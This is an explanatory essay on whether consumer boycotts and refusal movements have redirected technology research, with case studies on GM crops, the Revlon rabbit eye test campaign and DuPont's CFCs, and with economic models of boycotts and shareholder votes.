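# Have consumer refusal movements ever redirected a technology's development path?

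## What consumer refusal is, and what counts as redirecting a technology

A consumer refusal movement is an organised effort to get people not to buy or use a technology on principle, whatever its price or quality. Such movements have opposed genetically modified food, fur, nuclear electricity, the weedkiller glyphosate and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A technology's development path is the sequence of designs and uses that its developers pursue over years. The effect of refusal on that path is much harder to establish than its effect on shops, which is often easy to see, and people disagree about whether refusal has ever changed a technology's path.

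AI has revived the argument. In July 2026, 150 French public figures called for a boycott of generative AI, citing copyright, environmental damage and threats to creative jobs. *Boycotter l’IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, objected that companies deploy much of their AI in dealings with other companies, beyond the reach of individual shoppers, so opponents might do better to fight through law and regulation. Researchers who study the likely course of AI have also looked to history for guidance. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody stood to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms to other people. It covers restraint by anyone, including governments and scientists. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*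 draws on the cases of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. Consumer refusal is one possible source of such restraint, and it is open to people outside government and science.

### The instruments of refusal

A boycott is a public call to stop buying from a company or buying a kind of product. *Boycotts and buycotts*, a glossary entry from the sustainability think tank Hot or Cool, classes boycotts as collective action by citizen-consumers, aimed mostly at firms and less often at governments. A shopper who doesn't buy fur because it costs too much is not taking part in a boycott, even though the furrier loses the same sale.

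Campaigners who cannot reach millions of shoppers can instead press a large buyer, such as a retailer, restaurant chain or manufacturer, whose decision determines what those shoppers are offered. They seek a pledge, and its wording determines how much the company has to change. According to Huxiu's *从欧莱雅到联合利华* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, L'Oréal bars realistic AI-generated faces, skin and bodies from its public communications but sets no such limit on layout or colour correction. L'Oréal can therefore keep its promise and continue buying AI tools. The article also attributes such pledges to legal risk and brand image as well as consumer distrust, so a pledge alone is weak evidence that a movement forced a company to act.

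A "made without" label is a claim on a product that its maker did not use a given technology or substance. Armstrong, in *Process Labeling*, gives the American examples of "Non-GMO" orange juice and "rBST-free" milk; rBST is a synthetic hormone that farmers inject into cows to raise their milk yield. In October 2025, the clothing brand Aerie made a similar claim about its advertising, promising pictures with no AI and no retouching. These labels help buyers find an alternative to what they want to avoid, which a boycott alone does not do. Messer, Costanigro and Kaiser (2017), in *Labeling Food Processes*, reviewed the research and concluded that such labels, under independent oversight, can inform buyers and create value for producers. The labels can also stigmatise conventional food that nobody has shown to be harmful.

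Consumer refusal often runs alongside marches, lawsuits and campaigns for legislation, and the same organisations may be behind all of them. But each puts pressure on a company differently. A boycott threatens its revenue, a lawsuit threatens it with damages or an injunction, and a statute binds it whatever its customers want. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents refused to ride the segregated buses for more than a year from December 1955. The bus company lost their fares throughout, but segregation on the buses ended when the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against it. Judging what refusal can do therefore means considering the effects of the lost fares and the ruling separately, at least at first.

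### Lower sales, withdrawn products, new rules, different research

People who say that a boycott "worked" may mean that customers bought less, that a company withdrew a product or a plan, that a government made new rules, or that developers changed how they divide money and staff among possible research projects. Some of these outcomes often happen without the others.

In the summer of 1995, in one of Europe's best-known boycotts, Greenpeace called on drivers to avoid Shell because the company planned to destroy the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Shell's sales dropped considerably within days, above all in Germany, and the company gave up the plan within weeks, as Giugni (1998) recounts in *Was It Worth the Effort?* But the reversal concerned the disposal of a single structure and did not require Shell to research anything different.

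The other combinations are also possible. A firm can withdraw a product and keep developing the technology for another use. A government can restrict a use and leave the research legal. A developer can also change its research long before shoppers could notice, because new products take years to reach the market. A genetically modified (GM) crop, whose genes developers have altered by inserting DNA in a laboratory, takes 8 to 12 years to get from discovery to market.

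Of the four outcomes, only a change in research priorities can redirect a technology. Redirection here means a lasting shift of research from one line of work to another that would not have happened without the refusal. The definition requires a lasting shift because movements can lose what they win. Giugni and Bosi (2012), in *The impact of protest movements on the establishment*, cite the French student revolt of May 1968, which won a university reform in July that the government had begun to dilute by September. Research can also rebound. According to the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008), applications to test GM organisms outdoors in the EU fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, then rose to 111 in 2007, although some of the rise came from countries that had newly joined the EU.

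### Stopping, moving and replacing

When research falls in one place, the most likely explanations are that the work has stopped or that it has moved elsewhere. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, expected both to happen at once. Small European firms had already cut back their GM research and would probably start nothing new, while large companies would continue moving their research and trials out of the EU. The number of European trials falls in either case, so it can't show which has happened. A firm that moves abroad may pursue the same designs with the same people, in which case the country loses some of its research base but the technology's development path doesn't change. A claim of redirection therefore has to rest on research worldwide, or at least on research in every country that could plausibly take over the work.

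Replacing a technology requires more from a movement than stopping it, since somebody has to develop the alternative. David Hess, a sociologist of science, separates movements that oppose an industry from movements that promote a technology of their own. Brian Martin's review of Hess's *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry* gives the campaign against nuclear power and the campaign for renewable energy as examples. In *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements*, Hess (2005) followed wind energy, open-source software and nutritional therapies, and found that large corporations tended to take up the alternative and redesign it to suit their existing products. Activists and companies then fought over the design. Movements that only oppose a technology do not face this problem. By the definition above, the outcome can still be redirection even if the campaigners dislike it, because research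 has moved to a different line of work.

### How to see a change in research

Nobody can observe research priorities directly, and every stand-in for them has its own blind spots.

Budgets come closest, since they record what an organisation was willing to pay for. But companies usually publish one figure for all their research, and the headings in public budgets can mislead. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* summarises 50 projects from 2001 to 2010 on environmental impact, food safety, and risk assessment and management. Public worry about a technology can therefore raise spending on it, even if the extra money isn't meant to develop new products.

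Patents are public and dated, and they list the inventors' addresses, which helps to distinguish research that has moved from research that has stopped. But they omit whatever a company keeps secret, and they include inventions that a company never means to use and patents only to keep rivals out. A change in what the law allows people to patent can also change the number of patents even if the research continues as before.

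Field trials matter mainly for crops, which must go through them to reach the market. Before planting a GM crop outdoors in the EU, a developer must notify the authorities of the country concerned, and they send a summary to the European Commission, which keeps a database. A notification is only a declared intention, and the developer may later withdraw it. One trial of GM oilseed rape in Britain in 2003 got its permit but never took place. Notifications also vary widely in size. Under the rules that applied from late 2002, the average notification covered 3.8 years and 5.8 sites. The European Commission therefore also counted "site-years", multiplying each notification's years by its sites and adding up the results. Between late 2002 and 2007, France had about one and a half times as many notifications as Germany (73 to 50), but more than three times as many site-years (1,701 to 500).

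It is even harder to compare Europe with the United States, because American developers had to submit notifications every year and most European developers did not. Field trial counts also leave out work that is still in the laboratory. Lheureux and Menrad report that 11% of European laboratory projects on GM organisms involved health-related compounds such as antibodies, while developers submitted notifications for no more than 16 field trials of plants involving such compounds in eleven years.

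Product pipelines list what developers expect to sell, sorted by stage from gene discovery to just before launch. Unlike other measures, they look forward, but they are often wrong. In 2003, researchers working for the European Commission listed twenty combinations of crop and trait that they expected to reach the European market between 2008 and 2012. These crops should have been in their last round of trials by the end of 2007, but only one was, a potato with altered starch. A product may be missing because the science failed, regulators were slow or the developer had lost hope of finding buyers, and the list does not show which.

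Comparisons between pipelines of new crops also need to cover similar years. A 2004 survey identified 49 GM crops with improved quality due by 2015, while *International Trade and the Global Pipeline of New GM Crops* (2010) lists only 18 due between 2009 and 2015. But just 21 of the 49 crops in the earlier survey were due from 2010 on, so the drop over roughly the same years is from 21 to 18.

The remaining method is to ask developers why they cancelled projects. A European Commission study did so in 2003, using what Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* describes as a survey of European projects in the research phase. According to *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, a report from the EU's research news service, CORDIS, about 22% of respondents named legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling GM crop research,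 and others named low public acceptance or an uncertain market. Surveys are the only measure here that deals with motives, but the answers overlap. A market is uncertain partly because the public is hostile, and the law may be unclear for the same reason. Companies also have some interest in blaming regulators, who can change the rules, and less in blaming customers.

### What would have happened anyway

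Even if the measures agree and research really has shifted, it might have shifted without the movement. Giugni and Bosi regard this as the most fundamental problem in the study of what protest achieves. Giugni points out that even in the Brent Spar case, nobody can rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, caused Shell to back down. No one can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the movement.

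European GM field trials show how hard it can be to separate consumer refusal from other causes. Between 2003 and 2007, large companies' share of trial notifications rose from about 35% to almost 80%, as small firms and public institutes pulled back. The European Commission offered several explanations. Staff, land and equipment may have become too expensive, and small firms may have expected too little return in a market full of sceptical consumers. The law required costly paperwork and monitoring, and vandals had wrecked many trials, a loss that small firms found harder to absorb. For public institutes, GM may no longer have been cutting-edge research. A small firm that gave up in 2005 could have had nearly all of these reasons, and some contributed to others, since public hostility can lead to stricter rules, which raise costs.

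The usual remedy is to compare places, which helps up to a point. Notifications for GM plants in the EU fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, and Lheureux and Menrad found no decline on that scale in the United States, so it is unlikely that developers everywhere had lost interest. But Europe differed from the United States in both its shoppers and its law, since EU ministers had blocked new approvals, and the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Comparisons are more useful for showing when a movement does not deserve credit for a change. Trials of crops with altered nutrients, ripening or industrial uses declined in Europe from 1995, but they also declined in the United States, which suggests difficulties with the products themselves.

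There are three competing views of what refusal can do. The first is that buyers can redirect research because firms tend to do more research for products with larger expected sales (economists call this the market-size effect). If so, research should fall once buyers turn away, even if no law changes. The second is that refusal matters only when it changes the law, so research should continue until governments act. The third and most sceptical is that refusal divides the market but doesn't change research, because the refused product gets cheaper, other buyers take it up (an effect called leakage), and developers keep working for them.

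These views can be tested against five cases that differ in who bought the technology, who regulated it and what could replace it. Shoppers opposed GM crops in the same years that approvals were halted. "Made without" labels on non-GMO food, hormone-free milk and organic produce let people refuse a method of production and still buy the food. Nuclear power faced mass opposition, but most households could not choose where their electricity came from. Fur is a luxury that campaigners attacked in one region while people in another still wanted it. Glyphosate faced consumer pressure, lawsuits and weeds that had evolved resistance.

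## The view that buyers can redirect research

If companies do more research where they expect larger sales (the market-size effect), a movement can redirect research just by changing how many customers a company expects to have. It doesn't have to win over executives or legislators.

### From lost sales to cancelled projects

Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 25% chance of bringing in $500 million. The expected return is $125 million, so the company goes ahead. If the company expects a quarter of its buyers to refuse the product, the possible revenue falls to $375 million and the expected return to about $94 million. That is less than the project costs, so the company drops it.

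A company can make this calculation before anyone has refused to buy. If it sees an even chance of losing half its buyers, it reaches the same answer. By the same logic, a boycott should make little difference if the company expects it to fade before the product is ready, and a GM crop may be a decade from market when its developer has to decide.

If a quarter of the buyers left, a project with an expected return of $200 million would still be expected to return $150 million, well above its cost, so it would go ahead. The drop in research therefore depends on how many projects are only just worth doing, which economists have studied most closely in medicine.

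*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) models companies that choose which drugs to research. The company with the best drug for a condition earns a profit proportional to what patients spend on it, until a rival invents a better one. Companies add research on that condition until the expected profit no longer covers the cost. In the model, the rate at which new drugs arrive equals the number of inventions per dollar of research, times the profit from owning the best drug, minus the interest rate. A larger market therefore attracts more research, and a market below a certain size attracts none.

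Testing whether larger markets lead to more new drugs is difficult because good drugs also create large markets. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using changes in the US population that no drug company could have caused. They calculated how much each age group used each category of drug, then how each market would have changed as the baby boomers aged if those habits had stayed the same. New drugs for the middle-aged became more common and new drugs for the young became rarer. A 1% increase in a category's potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs, and to between 4% and 6% more drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States.

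Research rose roughly in proportion to actual sales, though these figures make it look more sensitive to demand. They measure its response to the potential market, which reflects only the number and income of people in each age group, while actual sales also depend on how much each person uses and spends. A 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales. Acemoglu and Linn also concluded that companies had responded to changes in the market 10 to 20 years in advance, as they would have to if expected sales guide research.

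Later work found a much weaker effect. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) used newer data and methods and estimated that a 1% larger expected market leads to only 0.23% more new drugs. On average, one more drug required $2.5 billion in additional revenue. By this estimate, losing a quarter of the market would reduce the number of new drugs by about 6%, compared with 25% if the effect were proportional. Both estimates support the view that demand steers research, but on the lower one a boycott would have to be enormous to stop a line of work.

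### Why large buyers count for more

A movement that relies on individual shoppers has to persuade a quarter of them, and keep them persuaded, to shrink a product's market by a quarter. A supermarket chain that sells 30% of the product can shrink the market by more than a quarter with one decision. In the example above, the chain's withdrawal would cut the expected return to $87.5 million, and the company would cancel the project.

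The chain may act even if very few of its customers object. Suppose 5% would shop elsewhere rather than buy the product, and the other 95% would accept a substitute at the same price without noticing. Switching to the substitute costs the chain almost nothing and keeps the 5%, so a small minority determines what the chain offers everyone. This works only if a substitute exists that is about as good and as cheap. Buyers of this kind played a part in the withdrawals of GM potatoes and GM wheat, and animal campaigners have used them too. Henry Spira, whose campaign against Revlon appears below, later persuaded McDonald's and other fast-food companies to supervise their suppliers more closely, according to The New York Times' *Henry Spira, 71, Animal Rights Crusader*.

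### Green values and car patents

The drug studies show what happens when customers disappear, but those customers had grown older and didn't object to the drugs. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the question by examining whether buyers' environmental values change what car companies invent.

In their model, buyers feel guilty or embarrassed about the pollution they cause and will pay extra for a cleaner product. Two firms with the same costs sell goods that can differ only in how much they pollute. If neither firm's product is cleaner, they can compete only on price, which reduces their profits. A firm that invents a cleaner version can charge more and still take the whole market.

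Suppose the new car pollutes half as much and buyers will pay 41% more for it. About 29% of the price is then profit. Had the firm invented nothing and fought a price war with its rival, it would have earned no profit, so the invention is worth 29%. Had the two firms colluded perfectly, each would have earned half of that amount without the invention, so the invention is worth only about 15%. Competition can therefore double the incentive to develop cleaner cars. But if buyers don't care about pollution, nobody will pay extra for the cleaner car, and competition gives firms no reason to develop it.

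The model puts this in one formula. The firm pays for enough research to have a chance z of making the invention, where

z = (Δ/κ)(1 − γ^(−δ)).

Here Δ is the degree of competition, from ½ for perfect collusion to 1 for a price war, and κ is the cost of research. The invention is γ times cleaner than the old product (2 in the example above), and δ is the strength of buyers' concern (½ in the example). Because Δ multiplies the term that contains δ, competition and buyers' concern each have more effect when the other is high.

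To test the model, Aghion and colleagues compared the patents of 7,060 firms in the car sector between two periods, 1998–2002 and 2008–2012. They counted patents on electric and hydrogen cars and related technology, such as batteries, as clean, and patents on the internal combustion engine as dirty. They measured attitudes using two international surveys covering 25 countries. Both surveys asked whether people would accept higher taxes to protect the environment. One also asked about paying higher prices, and the other about giving up part of one's income. They based each firm's exposure to these attitudes on where it had patented in earlier decades, a stand-in for where it sold its products.

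They measured competition by how far firms could raise prices above costs. A successful patent can itself raise a firm's prices, so they estimated the competition each firm faced from companies outside its own narrow branch of industry. They also allowed for fuel prices, environmental policy, national income and the country where each firm had its headquarters.

When a firm's exposure to pro-environmental attitudes rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread), its clean patents grew 16% faster than its dirty ones. Where competition was one standard deviation above average, the gap was 20%. Somewhat more than half of the effect came from additional clean patents and the rest from fewer dirty ones, as one would expect if firms were moving research from dirty to clean technology.

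Aghion and colleagues then compared this effect with that of fuel prices. Concern for the environment had fallen in most of the countries between 2000 and 2010. If it rose again by as much as it had fallen on average, and competition increased slightly, the clean share of patents would grow by 5.4 percentage points, almost all of it because of the change in attitudes. Fuel prices would have to rise by 17% worldwide to produce the same increase.

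During the decade, the clean share of patents grew by about 35 points even though environmental concern was falling. Fuel prices doubled and account for most of the growth, and environmental policy accounts for most of the rest. Changes in attitudes and competition together lowered the share by about one point, so although buyers' values may be able to steer research, they did not drive the growth in this period.

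The people in these surveys were also only telling an interviewer what they would be willing to pay, not boycotting anything, and the question common to both surveys concerned taxes. A car company might reasonably take a rise in such answers as a sign that stricter laws were coming, and controlling for existing laws doesn't rule that out. Buyers who prefer electric cars, like buyers of certified organic food, also have an alternative to buy, whereas some movements want a technology stopped without a replacement. The statistics have a weakness too. When Aghion and colleagues analysed the patents country by country, attitudes had a clear effect on the balance between clean and dirty research only where competition was stronger than average.

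### Revlon and the rabbit eye test

The best example of an organised boycott that changed research is the campaign against testing cosmetics on rabbits' eyes. In the Draize test, a technician put a substance into one eye of a conscious rabbit and checked the damage over the following days. Companies used the test on products that might get into a person's eye, from shampoo to oven cleaner.

Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher, described the campaign in *Fighting to Win* (1985), his chapter in Peter Singer's collection *In Defense of Animals*. He first privately asked Revlon, the industry leader, for a couple of hundred thousand dollars to develop a test that didn't use animals. A year of meetings and letters produced nothing. On 15 April 1980, a date given in Scientific American's *Beauty and the Beasts*, a full-page advertisement in the New York Times asked how many rabbits Revlon blinded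 "for beauty's sake". It urged readers to tell Revlon's president that they would not use the company's products until it funded a crash programme to find alternatives.

The boycott's demand was unusual because Revlon could meet it only by paying for research. Protests followed outside its New York offices in May and in Britain, Canada and Australia in September. In December, Revlon replaced its vice-president for public affairs, and within weeks it offered Rockefeller University $250,000 a year for at least three years. Spira mentions no fall in Revlon's sales. He thought the company was vulnerable because cosmetics firms sell dreams, and the rabbits threatened the industry's image. Revlon's offer fits the market-size effect if the company feared for its future sales, but it could have been protecting its reputation for other reasons.

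Other companies soon contributed. A catalogue of Spira's papers, WellBeing International's *Submissions from 1988*, lists an Avon announcement from 1981 pledging $750,000, the same total as Revlon's. Spira credits Avon with starting a center for alternatives at Johns Hopkins University. According to the center, known as CAAT, it was founded in 1981 with a three-year grant of $1 million from the cosmetics industry's trade association. Avon may have paid some of its pledge through the association, so adding the two sums could count some of the money twice.

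The money paid for new research. *In Vitro Cytotoxicity Assays* (Borenfreund and Borrero, 1984) describes work at Rockefeller that Revlon helped to fund. Borenfreund and Borrero exposed five kinds of cells to 34 chemicals and noted the highest dose of each that did almost no visible damage. The chemicals ranked in nearly the same order of toxicity in cells from rabbit corneas, mice, hamsters and a human liver tumour. Laboratories could therefore use cells that were easy to grow, without killing rabbits for fresh corneas. CAAT awarded its first 16 grants in 1982. According to CAAT's own timeline, in 1984 Exxon became the first company outside the cosmetics industry to fund the center, and federal money followed in 1989, so the research outlasted the campaign that had started it.

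Companies also changed their own practices. Revlon set up a panel to prevent unnecessary tests, and its use of rabbits fell 35%, from 2,210 in 1979 to 1,431 in 1981, before any replacement test was ready (Singer, 1999, *Henry Spira's Search for Common Ground on Animal Testing*). Spira later worried that universities were more interested in raising money than in completing the work, so he asked Procter & Gamble for an internal programme instead of a donation. The company replaced one test that used 300 rats at a time with a set of tests that used no live animals. CAAT later cited estimates that the US cosmetics industry had cut eye tests on live animals by 87%.

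Regulators took much longer to accept replacements. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the test methods that its member countries recognise. Kojima (2025), in *History of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test guidelines*, dates its first two eye tests without live animals to 2009. They use cattle corneas and chicken eyes, and could only partly replace the rabbit test. In 2022, the OECD adopted two guidelines that each allow laboratories to assess eye hazards without live animals, according to ICAPO (2022), a coalition of animal protection groups that takes part in the OECD's work. In 2025, the OECD extended one of them to surfactants, the cleaning agents in products such as shampoo (ICAPO, 2025). Cosmetics companies did some of the research. The Japanese company Kao, for example, developed an eye test that the OECD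 accepted in 2015.

By then the law was also pushing companies towards alternatives. The EU banned animal tests on finished cosmetics in September 2004 and on their ingredients in March 2009. In March 2009 it also began to ban the sale of cosmetics tested on animals elsewhere, though this ban did not cover tests for the most complex health effects, such as harm from repeated doses, until March 2013. The European Commission had concluded in 2011 that alternative tests for these effects would not be ready in time, but it kept the deadline.

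Governments also spent far more than Revlon had. The Commission provided about €238 million for research on alternatives to animal testing between 2007 and 2011, according to EUbusiness' *Full EU ban on animal testing for cosmetics* (2013). It and the cosmetics industry then each put €25 million into a joint project on repeated doses. The number of animals used for cosmetics tests in the EU fell from 8,988 in 2004 to 344 in 2009. But some testing had moved outside the EU, where companies were using an estimated 15,000 to 27,000 animals a year to test cosmetics for the European market before the last part of the sales ban took effect.

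The bans can't have caused the research of the 1980s, since the first came more than twenty years after Revlon's grant. But they make it hard to say how much credit consumers deserve for the later work, including the tests that regulators finally accepted.

### Was the request too easy to grant?

One objection is that Revlon agreed because Spira had asked for so little. He estimated his request at 0.01% of the company's gross revenues. He had also picked the Draize test partly because David Smyth, who headed a British group that defended animal research, had written that finding an alternative should pose no major scientific problem. On this reading, Revlon escaped bad publicity by paying a trivial sum for work that scientists would soon have done anyway.

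The objection is right about the cost. Revlon didn't have to give up any products or even stop using rabbits, and it stood to lose far more in sales than the research would cost. For a company told to abandon its most promising line of research, complying would cost far more than the lost sales.

Smyth was too optimistic about the science, though. After three years of funding from Revlon, Borenfreund and Borrero still thought it "neither prudent nor feasible" to replace tests on live animals, and proposed using cell cultures for preliminary screening. The rabbit eye test had no full replacement until 2022, 42 years after the advertisement.

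Some of that search would have happened without the boycott. Kojima dates the first work on non-animal tests to the 1960s, and ILO Encyclopaedia's *In Vitro Toxicity Testing* (2011) attributes the changes in safety testing from the mid-1980s to advances in cell biology as well as to social and economic pressure. But Revlon had left the same request unmet for a year when it was made privately, and granted it within about nine months of the advertisement. The boycott therefore probably brought the industry's money into the field sooner. It redirected research on how companies test cosmetics, but they could go on developing the same lipsticks and shampoos as before.

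## The view that refusal matters only when it changes the law

Revlon paid for research even though Spira mentioned no fall in its sales. People who doubt the power of shoppers consider this typical. They argue that lost purchases rarely hurt a company much, and that a boycott succeeds by damaging its reputation, worrying its investors or drawing legislators into the dispute. But a company can often repair its reputation with an advertisement or a donation, and investors may forget the matter within weeks. A law lasts longer and binds every competitor, so it can change what a whole industry expects to sell. They conclude that refusal redirects research only if it leads to a law, or at least the expectation of one.

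### How boycotts win concessions

Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, has studied American boycotts that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. The effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already declined.

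For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), King studied 133 boycotts of 189 companies. He counted the newspaper articles about each boycott and checked whether the target's share price over two days was lower than its past behaviour predicted. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more coverage but did not affect the share price when campaigners announced the boycott. Continuing coverage did lower it, by nearly 1% for each day in the national print media, according to Kellogg School (2011), the business school where King works.

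Sales seem to matter less. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King said that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. Shoppers buy out of habit, and those who join a boycott may never have been customers, as with animal rights activists who boycott KFC. French wine may be an exception. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites one study that found 26% lower sales of it in the United States after France opposed the Iraq war, and another that disputes this finding.

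Past studies summarised by King suggest that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In one of them, Monroe Friedman found that 24 of 90 boycotts at least partly succeeded. The rate probably overstates how well boycotts do in general, since most never reach a national newspaper. It is also a poor guide to whether companies will give up a technology. Religious grievances lay behind 23% of the boycotts in King's data and racial discrimination behind 13%, compared with 11% for environmental concerns and 9% for problems with products. The Toyota boycott, for example, counts as a success because the company withdrew an advertisement that campaigners considered racist and promised to spend more with minority businesses.

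Companies can also respond to bad publicity with publicity of their own. McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts in *Keeping up Appearances* and found that the targets significantly increased their public statements about their good values and works. Burger King, for example, bought newspaper advertisements in 1990 defending "traditional American values on television" after a Christian group objected to the programmes it sponsored. A company that can protect its reputation this way has little reason to change its research. Revlon could not protect its reputation with statements alone, because Spira had demanded the research itself.

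### Conceding to head off a law

Economists use the term "private politics" for campaigns that pressure companies directly instead of lobbying governments. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled such a campaign as a game between a company, an activist and a regulator. The company can bind itself to a permanent rule at any time, the regulator can impose one, and the activist can start a boycott or call it off. The activist has to spend money and effort on the boycott for as long as it continues.

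If there is no regulator, the activist keeps up the boycott in the hope that the company will give in. If there is a regulator, the activist boycotts to make government action more likely, and the company adopts its own rule to prevent the government from imposing one, which makes sense if its own rule would cost it less. In this case, the company benefits from being able to regulate itself and the activist is worse off, since a voluntary promise can replace a law.

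Competition also affects whether a boycott works. Egorov and Harstad argue in a summary for general readers, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018), that drivers could easily avoid Shell during the Brent Spar dispute because other stations sold almost the same petrol. Nestlé had a stronger market position in food and drink. Campaigners boycotted it for more than a decade over its marketing of infant formula but achieved little until regulators in many countries stepped in.

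Two boycotts are too few to test the theory, and Brent Spar fits only part of it. Shell gave in to its customers even though it had little reason to fear a law against its plan, which governments had supported.

### Why a vote can work where a boycott fails

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare two ways of influencing a company. People can leave, by boycotting its products or selling its shares, or they can stay and vote as shareholders. In their model, each company does harm worth *h* unless it pays *d* to become clean. Society gains from the clean-up if *h* is greater than *d*. Each person gives other people's welfare a weight λ between 0 and 1. Someone with a λ of 0.1 would give up 10 cents to benefit others by one dollar.

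A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company will vote for the clean-up if

λ[*h* − (1 − *s*)*d*] > *sd*.

The right-hand side is the shareholder's own loss. The left-hand side is the net benefit to others (the benefit to everyone else minus what the other shareholders pay), multiplied by the weight the voter gives it. If *s* is tiny, the voter loses almost nothing, and anyone who cares even slightly about others will support a clean-up that is worth its cost. If most shareholders are like this, the vote produces the best outcome for society.

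Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with a 1984 decision by the chemical company DuPont. It could have burned a toxic waste called PFOA for $19 million, but released it into the Ohio River, causing damage estimated at $350 million. Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market would own about one hundred-millionth of the company. Burning the waste would have cost that person 19 cents and given others a net benefit of $331 million. It would have cost an investor with a 20% stake $3.8 million, and that investor would have voted to pollute unless λ, the weight they put on other people's welfare, was above about 0.01.

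A shopper who boycotts dirty products can't share the cost in this way. They pay the full price difference between clean and dirty goods, *d*, on everything they buy, but cause only a small amount of clean-up. If λ*h* is less than three-quarters of *d* for every buyer, nobody boycotts. With DuPont's figures, at least some buyers would need a λ of about 0.04, meaning they would have to be willing to give up 19 cents to bring others a benefit of about $4.70. For every company to become clean, even the least generous buyer would need a λ that high.

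A partial boycott also achieves less than its size suggests. If a fraction *v* of buyers take part, the fraction of companies that become clean is

*v* − *kv*(1 − *v*).

Here *k* is larger when cleaning up costs more or when other buyers respond more strongly to lower prices. If *k* is ½, a boycott by 20% of buyers makes only 12% of companies clean. The difference is due to leakage, as other buyers take up the cheaper dirty goods. Selling shares has the same weakness, because other investors buy them at a slightly lower price. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study that found divestment from South Africa under apartheid had no effect on the share prices of South African companies.

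### What the result depends on

The case for voting assumes that most shareholders care at least a little about other people. If most are entirely selfish, voting achieves nothing and leaving works at least as well. Shareholders must also own small stakes, vote as if their own vote would decide the matter, and consider both the harm and the cost to other shareholders. If they considered only the harm, they would vote for clean-ups that cost more than they were worth. Someone also has to pay to put the proposal to a vote, and the result has to bind the company. Even then, voting doesn't help if one person controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook.

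The model favors boycotts by assuming that people can announce one, that companies will believe them and that the boycotters will keep their word. In practice, a shopper may go back to the cheaper product once companies have paid to become clean. Companies that foresee this have less reason to give in.

For the question of research, the model's most important assumption is that the clean technology already exists and everyone knows what it costs, so companies only choose whether to install it. The model also assumes that companies always prefer cleaning up to closing down, so it fits a campaign for a cleaner product better than a campaign to end a technology.

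The model also does not directly support laws over boycotts, since its voters are shareholders. But Broccardo and colleagues compare a shareholder vote to a tax, because everyone pays once the majority has decided. A law has the same advantage, since a person who would not pay extra for a cleaner product might still vote to make everyone pay. Broccardo and colleagues still see some advantages in shareholder votes over laws, because the votes can deal with one company at a time and apply across borders.

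### Spray cans and DuPont's research

The best evidence for this view comes from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used to cool refrigerators, make foam and propel aerosol sprays. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont then had more than half of US production capacity and almost a quarter of the world's.

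According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), buyers responded before the federal government did. In 1975, the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other large companies followed, which put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Some state legislators also moved quickly, banning CFC sprays in Oregon and requiring labels on them in New York. Demand was already falling when federal agencies proposed a phase-out. Three of those agencies banned most use of CFCs as propellants in March 1978 (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993).

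DuPont lost buyers for its CFCs but did not keep looking for substitutes, which suggests that lost buyers alone are not enough to redirect research. By the late 1970s, its scientists had identified several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The market for sprays had also changed too fast for DuPont to introduce a less harmful propellant. In 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped organise an industry group to oppose the proposal.

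The threat of further rules soon faded. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, reduced its estimates of future ozone loss, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, links the decision directly to Reagan taking office. DuPont said customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. The explanations are compatible, because customers could keep buying CFCs only as long as the law allowed it.

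Sprays had been the most visible use of CFCs, and public interest faded once they were gone. Meanwhile, CFC use in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam kept growing, and by the mid-1980s this growth had more than offset the earlier decline. Shoppers could easily switch deodorants but had no similar choice about the coolant in a refrigerator.

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The EPA began to call for deep cuts in CFC production, and DuPont's managers came to expect strict US rules. An internal review in 1986 concluded that the world should stop increasing CFC production, and in September the company publicly supported international limits. A year later, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving production of certain CFCs. By March 1988, DuPont was calling for a complete phase-out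 and was regarded as the leader in developing substitutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Substitutes for the main uses were still at least five years away.

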